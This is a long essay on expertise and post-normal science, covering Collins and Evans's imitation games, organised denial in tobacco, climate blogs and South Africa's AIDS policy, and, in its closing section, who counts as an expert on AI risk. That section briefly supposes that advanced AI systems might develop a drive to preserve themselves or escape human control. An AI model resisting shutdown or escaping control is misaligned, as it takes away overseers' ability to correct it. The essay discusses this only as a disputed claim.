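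Most people would reject the astrologer because astrological predictions don't work. Collins and Evans can't easily give this reply because they separated expertise from success. In the 2019 foreword, Collins counts it as progress that their account of expertise is "no longer hogtied by the criteria of truth and efficacy". On this account, an astrologer's failed predictions don't by themselves count against his expertise.

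Collins and Evans could try to judge whole fields by their results while forgiving individual experts their mistakes. Collins's earlier work makes this awkward too. He had argued that scientists in a serious dispute also disagree about which experiments were done properly, so they can be sure only in hindsight which tests succeeded. Astrologers could likewise say that the tests they failed were unfair.

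Collins and Evans therefore rely on continuity with existing science. But somebody has to recognise the continuity, and the scientists who should have recognised it in the Cumbrian farmers' knowledge didn't.

The test also gives existing science the benefit of the doubt in any conflict with another tradition. Funtowicz and Ravetz had suggested complementary medicine as a model for extended peer communities. A herbalist may know which plants make her patients sick, and that knowledge is continuous with pharmacology. She may also believe that the plants restore a patient's energies, a belief that has no such continuity. It is sensible to accept her evidence only on the first point, but this means judging herbalism by the standards of pharmacology, and Collins and Evans have no further argument for a herbalist who objects.

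Instead, they offer their preference for a society that respects scientific values. The boundary between fields therefore rests on that preference, whereas within a relevant field, experience separates experts from everyone else, and a regulator can check whether the fitter really serviced the filters.

In Collins and Evans's own scheme, preferences belong to the political phase, where every citizen has a say. If a democracy voted to consult astrologers, Collins and Evans could say that the choice was bad and try to change voters' minds, but they couldn't prove that it was a technical mistake. This limits their claim to have found a principled boundary. The boundary follows from stated values, and officials could apply it consistently, but it gives people who reject those values no reason to accept it.

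Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, offers the more practical answer that decision-makers in a democracy will have to rely on the views of mainstream scientific institutions. This would exclude the astrologer. But such institutions usually recognise people by their qualifications and publications, so an official who relied on them alone could easily miss the farmers and the fitter again.

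### Passing for a physicist

Collins and Evans have better evidence for interactional expertise, the ability to understand a practice by talking to the people who do it. They trace the idea partly to Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as severely disabled from birth but completely fluent in speech. Through conversation, she had apparently learned about many things she could never do.

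The boldest version of their claim, the *strong interactional hypothesis*, is that someone who has only talked to practitioners can become indistinguishable from them in any test that uses language alone.

To test for interactional expertise, they adapted the imitation game, a parlour game that Alan Turing made famous. A judge from a group sends written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who is pretending to. The harder it is for judges to tell them apart, the better the pretender understands the group.

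Blind people who pretended to be sighted did much better at this than sighted people who pretended to be blind. Both groups had to describe an experience they lacked, but Collins explains that blind people spend their lives among people who talk about seeing, while most sighted people rarely hear blind people talk about being blind. Collins and Evans had not really believed the strong hypothesis and were surprised that even this test didn't reveal its limit.

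Kalinin (2023), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience as a Way to Overcome the Crisis*, objects that an account of society built on interactional expertise reduces too much to language. Collins and Evans had already said that by language they mean a social practice full of tacit knowledge, not just words and grammar. They had also conceded that the strong hypothesis needs modifying, because some conditions present from birth affect early brain development.

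Collins then took the test as a gravitational-wave physicist. He had spent about ten years among these physicists but could not do their calculations or build their equipment. In the first test, which *Nature* reported in 2006, a physicist in the field emailed seven questions to Collins and to a second physicist in the field. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was from Collins. Seven said they couldn't tell which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

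If each of the nine judges had independently had a one-in-three chance of identifying Collins, all nine would have failed only about 3 per cent of the time. But they all read the same answers, so the result shows that Collins did well compared with one physicist on seven questions. The test also excluded mathematical questions, and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style.

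In 2015 Collins tried a more elaborate version, partly to find out how much he had forgotten. A Cardiff physicist set eight new questions. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. The markers saw the 72 answers in random order and scored each from 1 ("does not know" the physics) to 4 ("knows" it), so each person could score at most 32. The table shows the average total for each group.

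| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists familiar with Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Other physicists in the department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists familiar with Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

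The specialists rated Collins close to their colleagues and well above the other physicists, who did little better than the social scientists. This supports the third-wave claim that scientists have no special standing on technical questions outside their specialism. The result was striking because these physicists worked alongside the specialists, and the best of them had attended the specialists' seminars and reviewed their papers.

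The two social scientists with no knowledge of the field gave everyone nearly the same mark. Collins concludes that the public is very easy to fool, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from two people. The other pair of social scientists gave their highest marks to the specialists and Collins, although social scientists with similar knowledge had answered the questions badly. If a larger test confirmed this, it would be encouraging for citizens' panels, whose members have to compare experts' answers but not produce their own.

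One result went against Collins. He later asked two physicists from another university to mark the answers, and one gave the specialists 25 and Collins 19. Collins found this puzzling and suggested the marker might have been responding to style.

### What the games leave untested

The games tested understanding in writing, without mathematics, and not whether Collins could find a flaw in a real project. He had tried to do that in 2000, when he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype was already quiet enough, and that making the detector a hundred times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more laser light into the instrument that the full-size detector would need. It hadn't. Barish agreed that adding it could introduce noise,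 but he considered this a technical nuisance rather than a fundamental problem.

Collins's question was a good one for someone who couldn't do the calculations. But he later wrote that nothing depended on what he thought, because Barish had to take responsibility for the decision. He held that in esoteric science, even someone with interactional expertise should normally leave the decision to the core-set. An outsider's understanding of a field is therefore not enough to show that she should help decide a dispute within it.

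Interactional expertise also fades. In the 2015 test, Collins thought the physicists were wrong on a question about why engineers might build a detector underground. He was thinking of gravitational disturbances from changes in air density. He had missed that, over the previous decade, physicists had concluded that tiny seismic ripples in the ground mattered more.

Collins thought it a worse loss that he no longer knew whom to take seriously. Among the emails he saved from the first two days after LIGO's first detection in 2015, he counted 45 senders and roughly knew only 20. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. Collins and Evans consider this kind of knowledge essential, but the test questions did not measure it. Their example is a respectable-looking paper that Weber published in 1996. Collins found that nobody else in the field had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility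 with other physicists. An outsider who had learned all the physics from journals would not have known to ignore it.

### What citizens usually bring

Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy proposed in 2014 that anyone who can talk "interestingly and productively" with specialists should count as having interactional expertise. This definition was close to the one Collins and Evans had published in 2002. Plaisance and Kennedy hoped it would help scientists recognise what laypeople and other stakeholders can contribute.

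Collins and Evans replied that their original definition had been careless, and that the broader concept would be "interactional expertise lite". Under the broader concept, a parent who had read widely about the MMR vaccine and felt strongly about it might qualify, even if she had never spent time among vaccine safety researchers. They suggested asking how long someone has spent talking with the specialists, and whether she knows which publications the specialists take seriously. They also wanted any definition to exclude somebody, and proposed the MMR dispute as a test of whether it does.

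This keeps the concept demanding, but very few citizens will ever meet the standard. Collins and Evans acknowledge that those who could join a dispute through interactional expertise are "a very small set of cases". More often, citizens bring contributory expertise of their own, as the sheep farmers did, and the farmers would have failed a test of whether they could speak the scientists' language. The AIDS activists are a better example of laypeople who learned that language, but Collins and Evans note that Epstein thought they had overstated how much it contributed to the activists' success.

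The imitation games are therefore good evidence for a kind of expertise that seldom determines whether a citizen should take part. They give much less support to the more important claim that officials will assess evidence better if they include people with relevant experience and exclude people who have only a stake. To test that claim, researchers could give several panels the same file on the factory, include someone like the fitter on half of them, and count how many of the file's known errors each panel found.

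## Does extension give organised denial a platform, and can it be kept out?

An experiment with panels would reveal little if some members did not want to find the errors in the file. The third objection to post-normal science stems from this possibility. Critics fear that groups practising organised denial, a coordinated effort to make a well-supported finding look unsettled, will join an extended peer community as stakeholders and stop everyone else from reaching a conclusion.

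### Why doubt is cheap

Suppose the regulator now wants to lower the limit on what the factory already emits, and the company opposes this. Its consultant sends the panel thirty objections, including that nobody has tested the model in fog and that the health survey didn't ask about hobbies that involve paint. Each objection takes him twenty minutes, or ten hours in all. The panel's one specialist needs two days to check each of them properly. If she works one day a week for six months, she has 26 days and can answer 13. Even if all thirty objections are worthless, 17 will still be open when the panel reports.

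The company doesn't need to convince anyone that the solvent is safe, because it gains for as long as the regulator waits. Delay doesn't always favour industry, though. In the original dispute the company was asking to release more vapour, so the residents would have gained from raising more objections than anyone had time to answer.

Open forums also favour people who have the resources to keep contributing. In *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (2021), Coan, Boussalis and colleagues collected 255,449 documents on climate change that 33 contrarian blogs and 20 conservative think tanks produced between 1998 and 2020, or about 30 a day for 23 years. Many must have repeated one another, and the total doesn't show how many people read them, but a panel that had promised to consider every submission could not have kept up with that volume.

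Finally, being admitted gives a participant standing. A newspaper reader who learns that a panel has heard from both sides may reasonably infer that there are two credible sides. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from blog comments rather than official panels. In *Science by social media*, Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2019) showed people blog posts that either supported or rejected the scientific consensus on climate change, followed by readers' comments that did the same. People's beliefs afterwards depended partly on how widely they thought other readers shared the post's opinion. A seat on an official panel probably impresses people more than a blog comment does.

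### Forums that lost one side

In the captured forums Collins and Evans describe (the Dutch and Austrian conferences on power and the American one on 2,4,5-T), one side of an ordinary dispute stayed away. They explain that such disputes are about interests and resources as well as facts, so the parties treat a forum as another resource in the fight.

Collins and Evans do not say that anyone in either case was denying a settled finding. The examples show that a forum can fail even when everyone in it has a legitimate case, because once one side has left, agreement among those who remain does not settle the dispute.

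Collins and Evans thought it more useful to acknowledge a controversy, even in a badly organised forum, than to repress it or deny that it was legitimate. That is good advice about nuclear power, where people really did disagree, but not when somebody has invented the controversy to get it publicly acknowledged.

### What happened on the climate blogs

Blogs are the closest thing to an extended peer community with no admission rule. According to *Mapping the climate sceptical blogosphere* (Sharman, 2013), Ravetz himself argued that the blogosphere had made post-normal science a reality, because bloggers debated the quality of scientific work in public.

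The climate blog Klimazwiebel (2010) was less enthusiastic about the same debates. In March 2010, a few months after someone stole or leaked climate researchers' emails from the University of East Anglia, it complained that scientists were turning their fans into a mob and that "the applause of the audience is the new peer-review".

Sharman set out to find which sceptical blogs mattered most. In March and April 2012 she searched for "climate blog", then followed the lists of recommended links on the blogs she found. She kept the 171 blogs that were in English, were mainly about climate change, and expressed doubt that the world was warming, that people were causing it, or that it would do much harm.

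The blogs were loosely connected. Only about 6 per cent of the possible links between them existed, and most links went one way. A few blogs were central to the network, and Sharman picked out three by combining measures of their position with estimates of their traffic. She then read 20 posts from each.

| Blog | Blogs in the network linking to it | Estimated monthly visitors | Estimated monthly page views | Posts about science, out of 20 |
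|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watts Up With That | 93 | 140,000 | 2,100,000 | 20 |
| Climate Audit | 76 | 19,000 | 200,000 | 19 |
| JoNova | 55 | 22,000 | 200,000 | 10 |

In a random sample of 20 less central blogs, 13 were mostly about policy and 6 mostly about science. The most prominent sceptics were therefore the ones who argued about temperature records and computer models, and Sharman suggests that their readers valued them as an alternative source of expertise. She counted any post that discussed scientific data, methods, theories or institutions as "science", however weak its argument, so her figures show that bloggers were reviewing climate science but don't measure how well they did it.

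Harvey, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Internet Blogs, Polar Bears, and Climate-Change Denial by Proxy*, came closer to measuring that. They found 90 blogs that mentioned both polar bears and Arctic sea ice, and classed 45 as science-based and 45 as denying or playing down man-made warming. They also collected 92 peer-reviewed papers on bears and ice. They recorded which of six positions each blog and paper took, such as that the ice was declining rapidly or that the bears would adapt.

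The science-based blogs agreed with the papers, and the denier blogs mostly didn't. Anthropocene's *There's little middle ground in Internet discussions of climate change* (2017) summarises the charts. Virtually all of the 44 statements about sea ice on the science-based blogs said that it was shrinking, compared with only a handful of the 85 on the denier blogs. About half of those 85 said that the ice was growing or recovering, and the other half said that natural variation made its future impossible to predict.

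Some of this was bound to happen, since blogs sorted by whether they accept man-made warming will also disagree about ice. Climate Audit's *Polar Bears, Inadequate data and Statistical Lipstick* (2017) attacked the study's data and statistics. Bart Verheggen, who co-wrote the study, replied in Skeptical Science's *How blogs convey and distort scientific information about polar bears* that the statistical analysis mainly served to show the results in one picture, and that the critics' own versions of the picture showed the same gap between the two groups. He seems to be right about the gap. But the research team wasn't neutral. It included Michael Mann, whose "hockey-stick" graph of past temperatures was one of the sceptics' main targets, and two polar-bear researchers whose work the paper used as evidence.

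About 80 per cent of the denier blogs (36 of 45) relied on one other blog, Susan Crockford's *Polar Bear Science*, as their main source on polar bears. Someone who read all 36 would have thought that many reviewers had reached the same conclusion, when most of them were passing on Crockford's. Extended peer review depends on participants who check things for themselves, and very few of the bloggers seem to have done so on this subject.

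Harvey and colleagues also explain why bloggers who doubted climate change wrote so much about bears. The evidence for man-made warming is too extensive to refute piece by piece, so the bloggers targeted one famous piece as a "keystone domino" that would bring down the rest. A panel that judged each objection separately could miss this tactic, because even a fair answer about bears leaves the impression that warming itself was in question.

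### Claiming to be an expert

The third wave was meant to help with cases like this by asking what experience a person has. A linguistic study of three contrarian climate blogs and two that accepted mainstream climate science, about 449,000 words in total, shows how easily bloggers can claim the right kind. It used Collins and Evans's categories to describe how the writers presented themselves. Simon Turnill, an engineer and lawyer who ran *Australian Climate Madness*, offered to review the evidence dispassionately and report it more reliably than specialist journalists. Leo Goldstein, a mathematician and cyber-security expert, promised a non-political blog that applied the scientific method. The study treats both as claims to interactional and contributory expertise. Marc Morano of *Climate Depot* said in a documentary, "I'm not a scientist, but I do play one on TV occasionally," which was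 a franker account of himself than Turnill or Goldstein gave.

The contrarian bloggers' choice of words didn't fit these promises. When they wrote about "bias" in climate science, they usually meant left-wing politics, while bloggers on the other side tended to mean faulty instruments, badly chosen data or industry funding. The contrarians mocked peer review as "pal review" but didn't identify any specific fault in how it worked. The samples, 34 uses of "bias" on one side and 38 on the other, are too small to support conclusions about sceptical blogs in general.

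These claims would count for little without long contact with climate scientists, but readers of the blogs cannot tell whether a writer has had any. The third-wave boundary depends on somebody checking who has relevant experience and who only says they do, and nobody checks this on a blog.

### Sceptics against post-normal science

Climate sceptics have mostly attacked post-normal science, though they might have been expected to welcome it if it offered organised denial a platform. In *‘Post-normal science’ is perfect for climate demagogues*, published in the *Spectator*, Delingpole (2010) called it no science at all. He thought it had given climate researchers permission to stop trying to be objective.

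A journalist named Macrae repeated the complaint in 2025, writing that the conclusions of post-normal science rest on consensus, by which he meant "informed guesses", rather than on testable theories. The neurologist Steven Novella (2025), in *Is Climate Science "Post Normal" Science*, answered that all science requires judgement, because scientists have to weigh observations, experiments and models that sometimes conflict. He added that people can test climate models by waiting to see whether their predictions come true, and that models published since 1973 have generally predicted the warming quite well.

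Novella was defending climate science more than post-normal science, but Macrae had also misdescribed post-normal science, by leaving out that it still requires finding the facts. Passages from a *Special issue on postnormal climate science* (2012), which the climate scientist Judith Curry reprinted on her blog, say that in post-normal problems finding the facts is "necessary but no longer sufficient".

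Sceptics were friendlier when Ravetz criticised their opponents. Early in 2010 he published a critique of the East Anglia researchers on Watts Up With That. *Climategate and ‘Post-Normal Science’*, an article in the Australian magazine *Quadrant*, later called it "damning" and an important moment in the affair. The next year he helped to organise a workshop in Lisbon on reconciliation in the climate debate. Curry (2011), in *Lisbon Workshop on Reconciliation*, thanked him, then asked who wanted to be reconciled. She doubted that mainstream researchers and sceptical bloggers had ever had normal relations to restore.

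At least one prominent sceptical blog gained a respectable guest through post-normal science, but the sceptics' case doesn't depend on it. Delingpole and Macrae accuse climate researchers of abandoning real science, and Sharman's three central blogs became known for challenging the science directly. People who argue like this want readers to picture science as purer than any working scientist would recognise, so that climate research falls short. A theory that treats uncertainty and disputed values as normal is of little use to them.

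### The tobacco industry hired scientists

Defenders of extension can reply that the most successful campaign of organised denial in the last century worked through credentialled scientists, so it didn't need an extended peer community. This is a better reply than pointing to their own enemies.

*Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) describes how the heads of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 to discuss research linking smoking to lung cancer. The companies hired a public-relations firm, and in January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to support research into the question. They then funded a great deal of it. Some of the money went to respectable work on other possible causes of disease, such as heredity, which the companies could cite whenever anyone blamed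 cigarettes. They also gained friendly witnesses for lawsuits and official hearings. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson summed up the strategy as "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

The tobacco industry recruited eminent scientists. Clarence Cook Little, the first scientific director of the industry's research committee, was a geneticist who had been president of the University of Michigan and had run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. Frederick Seitz, who advised the cigarette company R. J. Reynolds on its medical research grants from 1979, was a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. In Britain the industry retained R. A. Fisher as a consultant. Fisher had invented many of the statistical methods that medical researchers use, and he argued that the same genes might both make people want to smoke and give them cancer.

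A rule based on formal qualifications would not have kept these men out. The third-wave boundary would exclude Seitz, a solid-state physicist with no specialist experience of smoking and disease. It is harder to apply to Little, who had studied heredity and cancer in mice for years, and to Fisher, whose question about cause and effect needed an answer.

The campaign against climate science had similar help. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation*, a literature review, reports that large oil and coal companies worked through trade associations and front organisations for decades. It also cites a count of 141 books promoting environmental scepticism between 1972 and 2005, 130 of which had links to conservative think tanks. Authors with such backing have a platform without joining a residents' panel.

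Outsiders also helped to expose the tobacco companies. In 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco, received a box containing thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's internal papers from an anonymous sender. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had copied them. Journal referees had no way to learn what was in these papers, which are an excellent example of Funtowicz and Ravetz's extended facts.

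This reply shows only that excluding outsiders doesn't keep denial out. Including them could still make denial easier, because a campaign that once needed a scientist of Seitz's standing can now do a good deal with a blog and a confident tone. The reply does change what officials should look for. If denial can come from a former president of the National Academy of Sciences as well as from an amateur blogger, they need a way to recognise it that doesn't depend on who is speaking.

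### A president and a drug

South Africa shows how a government can mistakenly give organised denial a platform. In October 1999 President Thabo Mbeki told parliament that a large scientific literature described the HIV drug AZT as a danger to health. Doctors wanted to give it to pregnant women to protect their babies from infection. In May 2000 he convened a panel of more than thirty people to advise him on AIDS, and gave a large share of the seats to people who denied that HIV causes the disease. They included Peter Duesberg, a virologist at Berkeley and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences.

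The panel met twice and could not agree. Its 2001 report gave separate recommendations from the members who accepted that HIV causes AIDS and from those who did not. AIDS researchers worldwide were far less divided. In July 2000, more than 5,000 scientists and doctors had signed the Durban Declaration, which called the evidence that HIV causes AIDS clear-cut. Mbeki's choice of members had turned a few dissenters into one side of an official debate.

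In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) estimated the harm done by the government's policy. They compared the number of people who received HIV drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number that the government could reasonably have treated. By 2005 the government was treating 23 per cent of those who needed the drugs, and they judged that it could have been treating half. They concluded that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths and to 35,000 babies being born with HIV.

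The total depends on how many patients the government could have treated. Half was a cautious assumption, since Botswana and Namibia were treating 85 and 71 per cent by then, though both countries have much smaller populations. The estimate also covers the whole policy, not just the panel. Mbeki had stated his doubts publicly seven months before the panel first met and might have delayed treatment without it, but the panel gave him a reason to call the question open.

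Martin Weinel, a sociologist who worked with Collins and Evans, asked how a politician could have known that it wasn't. In *Primary source knowledge and technical decision-making* (2007) he argued that Mbeki had gone wrong by reading scientific papers himself, many of them on the internet. An outsider can't tell from the papers alone which claims specialists have stopped taking seriously. Someone who came across Joseph Weber's late paper on gravitational waves would have had the same difficulty.

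Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, proposed four criteria for telling a genuine controversy from a counterfeit one, which exists in political debate but not among the relevant experts. The dissenters' claims should be continuous with existing science. The dissenters should have relevant expertise. They should have done scientific work to support their claims, such as experiments or publications that specialists would recognise as contributions. And the two sides should be arguing explicitly with each other.

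The first criterion doesn't settle the AZT dispute, because critics of the drug wrote in the language of biochemistry and cited other scientists' results. They have more trouble meeting the second. Duesberg knew a lot about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but he had not treated AIDS patients or run trials of AZT. Anthony Brink, whose writing helped draw Mbeki's attention to the drug, was a lawyer.

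The critics do worst on supporting work. In 1994 Connor and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that AZT cut the share of babies infected by their mothers from about 25 to about 8 per cent. The critics had no trial that contradicted this, and their most substantial publication was a long review of other people's research. Researchers were explicitly arguing about how short a course would work and which drug was cheapest, but not about whether treatment did mothers and babies more harm than good. Weinel concluded that the controversy was counterfeit.

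His verdict is convincing, but it depends on stating the question precisely. AZT is toxic and can cause severe anaemia. In 1994 a large European trial found that giving it early to infected people without symptoms did not help them live longer. A minister who asked whether doctors disagreed about AZT could therefore have been told, truthfully, that they did. The counterfeit part was the suggestion that they disagreed about a short course for pregnant women. This is the framing problem that Wynne raised, and Weinel's criteria don't remove it, because somebody must first choose which controversy to test.

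The criteria also give no reason to exclude laypeople. The Treatment Action Campaign, whose members included many people living with HIV, sued the government alongside a paediatrician and a children's-rights group to make it supply nevirapine, another drug that protects newborn babies from HIV. They won in the Constitutional Court in July 2002. Most of the campaigners were not scientists, but they understood what the specialists agreed on far better than the president did.

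### Can a test spare the honest critic?

Weinel's test checks whether experts are really arguing, but an argument among experts can also do harm. In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) asked when dissent hinders the growth of knowledge. Researchers who have to keep answering hostile objections have less time for their own work. If critics also threaten and insult them, they may avoid a subject or state their findings more weakly than the evidence warrants.

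They set out four conditions that are enough, when all of them hold, to make dissent from a finding harmful in this way:

1. Wrongly rejecting the finding would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research violates the established standards of its field.
3. It shows little tolerance for risks to producers, at the expense of risks to the public.
4. The two kinds of risk fall mainly on different people.

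A producer's risk is that a regulator will restrict something harmless, and the public's risk is that the regulator will allow something dangerous. Suppose the company's toxicologist tested the solvent on a strain of rat that he knew to be unusually resistant to it. This case meets all four conditions. A wrong reassurance would be serious if the solvent damages children's nerves. His choice of rat breaks the rules of good testing, and it protects the company from an unnecessary limit by exposing children to a greater risk.

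The test has the advantage of not requiring proof of motive. It would catch a toxicologist who had sincerely persuaded himself to use that strain, as well as one who was following orders.

Biddle and Leuschner's list misses the deadliest case in this section, because that case does not meet the last two conditions. Mbeki presented himself as protecting poor patients from a drug company's toxic product, which is the reverse of favouring the producer. And the people who would have suffered if AZT had been too dangerous were the same mothers and babies who suffered because they did not get it. Biddle and Leuschner can answer that they offered sufficient conditions and never claimed to cover every kind of harmful dissent, but an official who used their list to screen out dissent would not have excluded Mbeki's dissenters.

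Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann (2018) have the opposite worry, that people who use tests to identify harmful dissent will silence critics whom science needs. They argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* that no available test reliably separates harmful dissent from useful dissent. Experts disagree about whether a study has met the standards of its field, and sometimes the critic is objecting to the standards themselves. How severe a mistake would be also depends on values. A resident who works at the factory may think closing it would be as bad as a few more headaches.

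Each of Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions is unsafe to use on its own. A smell diary does not meet the standards of air-quality research, and the Cumbrian farmers had no published studies. Neither the diary keepers nor the farmers would meet all four conditions, because neither group was trying to spare a producer at the public's expense. But a busy official is unlikely to work through all four, and will probably remember the one about standards, which is the one most likely to exclude people like the farmers.

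The study of polar-bear blogs shows that even careful people can easily misapply a simpler test. Harvey and thirteen colleagues recommended judging a critic by her data, funding, credentials and language. According to Anthropocene, Crockford had done no research and published no peer-reviewed papers on polar bears. In *Corrigendum*, Harvey, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) had to clarify what their paper said about her expertise and financial links, two of the things they had recommended checking. The corrected text says only that she had done no original research and published no peer-reviewed articles on how sea ice affects polar-bear populations, and that the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, had previously paid her to write reports. The narrower statement still counts against her as an authority on the bears' future.

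Judging critics by their language would be worse still. *Foundations of climate change denial* reports that attacks on scientists' integrity have become a major theme of climate denial. Insults are therefore some evidence of denial, but people who believe a factory is poisoning their children also tend to be rude.

Some critics are useful even if they are wrong about the larger question. Steve McIntyre, who wrote Climate Audit, described reviewing a paper that defended the hockey-stick graph against his criticisms. He asked the authors for the result of a statistical check. By his account, they refused, and the journal's editor stopped using him as a reviewer instead of rejecting the paper. This is only one side of a long quarrel, but referees are supposed to ask for missing results, and the result would be just as informative if his motives were bad.

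De Melo-Martín and Intemann also doubt that attacking dissenters would help, because it doesn't address people's reasons for distrusting scientists. The journalist who reported the polar-bear study for Anthropocene similarly suggested that many people reject climate science because of their political identity, so learning that a blog has no basis in science might not change their minds.

Their argument is strongest against silencing people, which Biddle and Leuschner's conditions don't require. Saying that research has favoured a producer over the public is a criticism, and dissenters have no right to escape criticism. The argument is weaker as advice to a regulator who has thirty objections and one specialist to answer them. If she refuses to judge which objections deserve the specialist's time, the consultant who wrote them will in effect decide how that time is spent.

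The regulator can make that choice without deciding whether he is a denier. She can trace the source of each objection before sending any to the specialist. If eighteen of the thirty rest on the same unpublished rat study, the specialist can deal with them together, just as a reader who knew that 36 blogs relied on Crockford's could treat them as one source. The regulator can publish each answer and refuse to reopen it until someone brings new evidence. She can also make the company pay for checking its own objections. The same charge would silence the resident with the diary, so it would have to depend on what each party can afford.

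## Who counts as an expert on AI risk?

People disagree about which specialists should answer questions about AI risk. The term covers harms ranging from a chatbot giving a patient bad advice to an AI system escaping human control and killing everyone, and no single group of researchers works on all of them.

### Councils on AI

AI fits Funtowicz and Ravetz's description of a post-normal problem well. McQuillan (2023), a lecturer in social computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, proposed treating it as one in written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He recommended an extended peer community that would add "those who are directly affected" to the technical experts.

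He wanted "councils on AI" in the places where companies build the models and where other people have to work or live with them. Technology workers would take part because they can often foresee what a product will do. So would local communities and members of professions that the models are already changing, from journalism to healthcare. The councils would send their conclusions to regulators, who would set rules for everyone. One of his precedents is the Lucas Plan of the 1970s, in which workers at a large arms company designed alternative products, including wind generators and kidney dialysis machines. The plan is good evidence that workers can invent useful things, but assessing evidence about a danger is a different skill.

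The relativism objection does not apply to this proposal. McQuillan says that including marginalised people can make conclusions "more objective and robust", and he complains about hype and misinformation. Both positions assume that some claims about AI are better supported than others.

The membership objection applies to the communities in McQuillan's proposal, but not to the technology workers and professionals, who would also qualify under the third wave because of their experience. A nurse whose hospital uses a language model to write up consultations knows how often busy colleagues sign the notes without reading them. If the developer assumed that staff would check every note, she is in the same position as the farm workers who knew that nobody could take the official precautions with 2,4,5-T. Communities, however, would join because the models affect them, and the models may affect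 everyone. McQuillan describes the networks as "open to all", which sets no limit on membership.

McQuillan recognises that members would need enough technical understanding to distinguish what the models can do from what the industry claims, and he proposes to teach them. But a lot would depend on the teacher. In his own evidence, he calls the dangers of rogue AGI "fake". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the mental abilities of a person.) He also describes warnings about human extinction as a form of hype. A council taught by him would start out believing that one of the main questions was closed, while a council taught by a worried engineer might start out believing the opposite.

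The inquiry began with a more conventional idea of expertise. At its first public hearing, the Communications and Digital Committee questioned the chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the head of the Alan Turing Institute, a Cambridge professor of machine learning and the head of public policy at the company Stability AI. None of them appeared as someone whose job the models had changed. The committee heard from the company's representative even though he had an obvious stake in the answers.

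### Which questions can specialists close?

Collins and Evans's types of science can help us decide whom to ask, as long as we apply them to individual claims rather than to AI as a whole.

| Claim | Type of science | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A certain model solves a third of a set of hard programming problems | Normal | Anyone competent who runs the test |
| Sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves | Golem | Researchers who train and test such systems, eventually |
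| Over 20 years, AI will make people worse at forming relationships | Historical | Nobody soon, because too much else is changing |
| AI will cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Reflexive historical | No core-set, because the outcome depends on what people do about it |

Specialists can test claims about what current systems do, and outsiders without relevant experience have little to add. But the answers go out of date quickly, and can do so before a panel has agreed on them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives an example from METR, which measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete. On 20 April 2026, the best model METR had measured could finish tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half, with an 80 per cent success rate. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model,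 which managed tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The self-preservation claim is also hard to refute. If researchers test a model and find no drive to preserve itself, someone who believes the claim can say that the model wasn't advanced enough. Specialists can settle the question for the generation of systems they test, but people are usually arguing about the next generation.

Claims about long-run catastrophe are different because they are partly claims about what governments will do. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the May and June 2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. The panel considered an AI catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2 per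 cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. Some forecasters thought that smaller disasters would frighten governments into protective measures before deaths reached that level. Others were less hopeful, and no experiment on a computer could have resolved the disagreement.

Waiting may not resolve it either. If governments take the 10 per cent seriously and restrict the most powerful systems, and the century ends without a catastrophe, some people will say the restrictions worked and others will say there was never any danger.

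Some estimates of AI risk are better than others, because most depend partly on claims that specialists can check. If someone gives a very low figure because he thinks AI can't write working software, a test can show that his reason is false. But many different estimates would pass all such checks, and among those a specialist's figure has little more authority than a well-informed outsider's. The relativism objection therefore has some force here, though this is because evidence is scarce, not because outsiders are involved.

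### A Nobel laureate on the end of the world

Governments and newspapers often turn to the most eminent machine-learning researchers for forecasts of catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes how far apart these forecasts are. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Yann LeCun, who is about as eminent, thinks the probability is effectively zero. All three know how neural networks work, so that knowledge can't settle the question.

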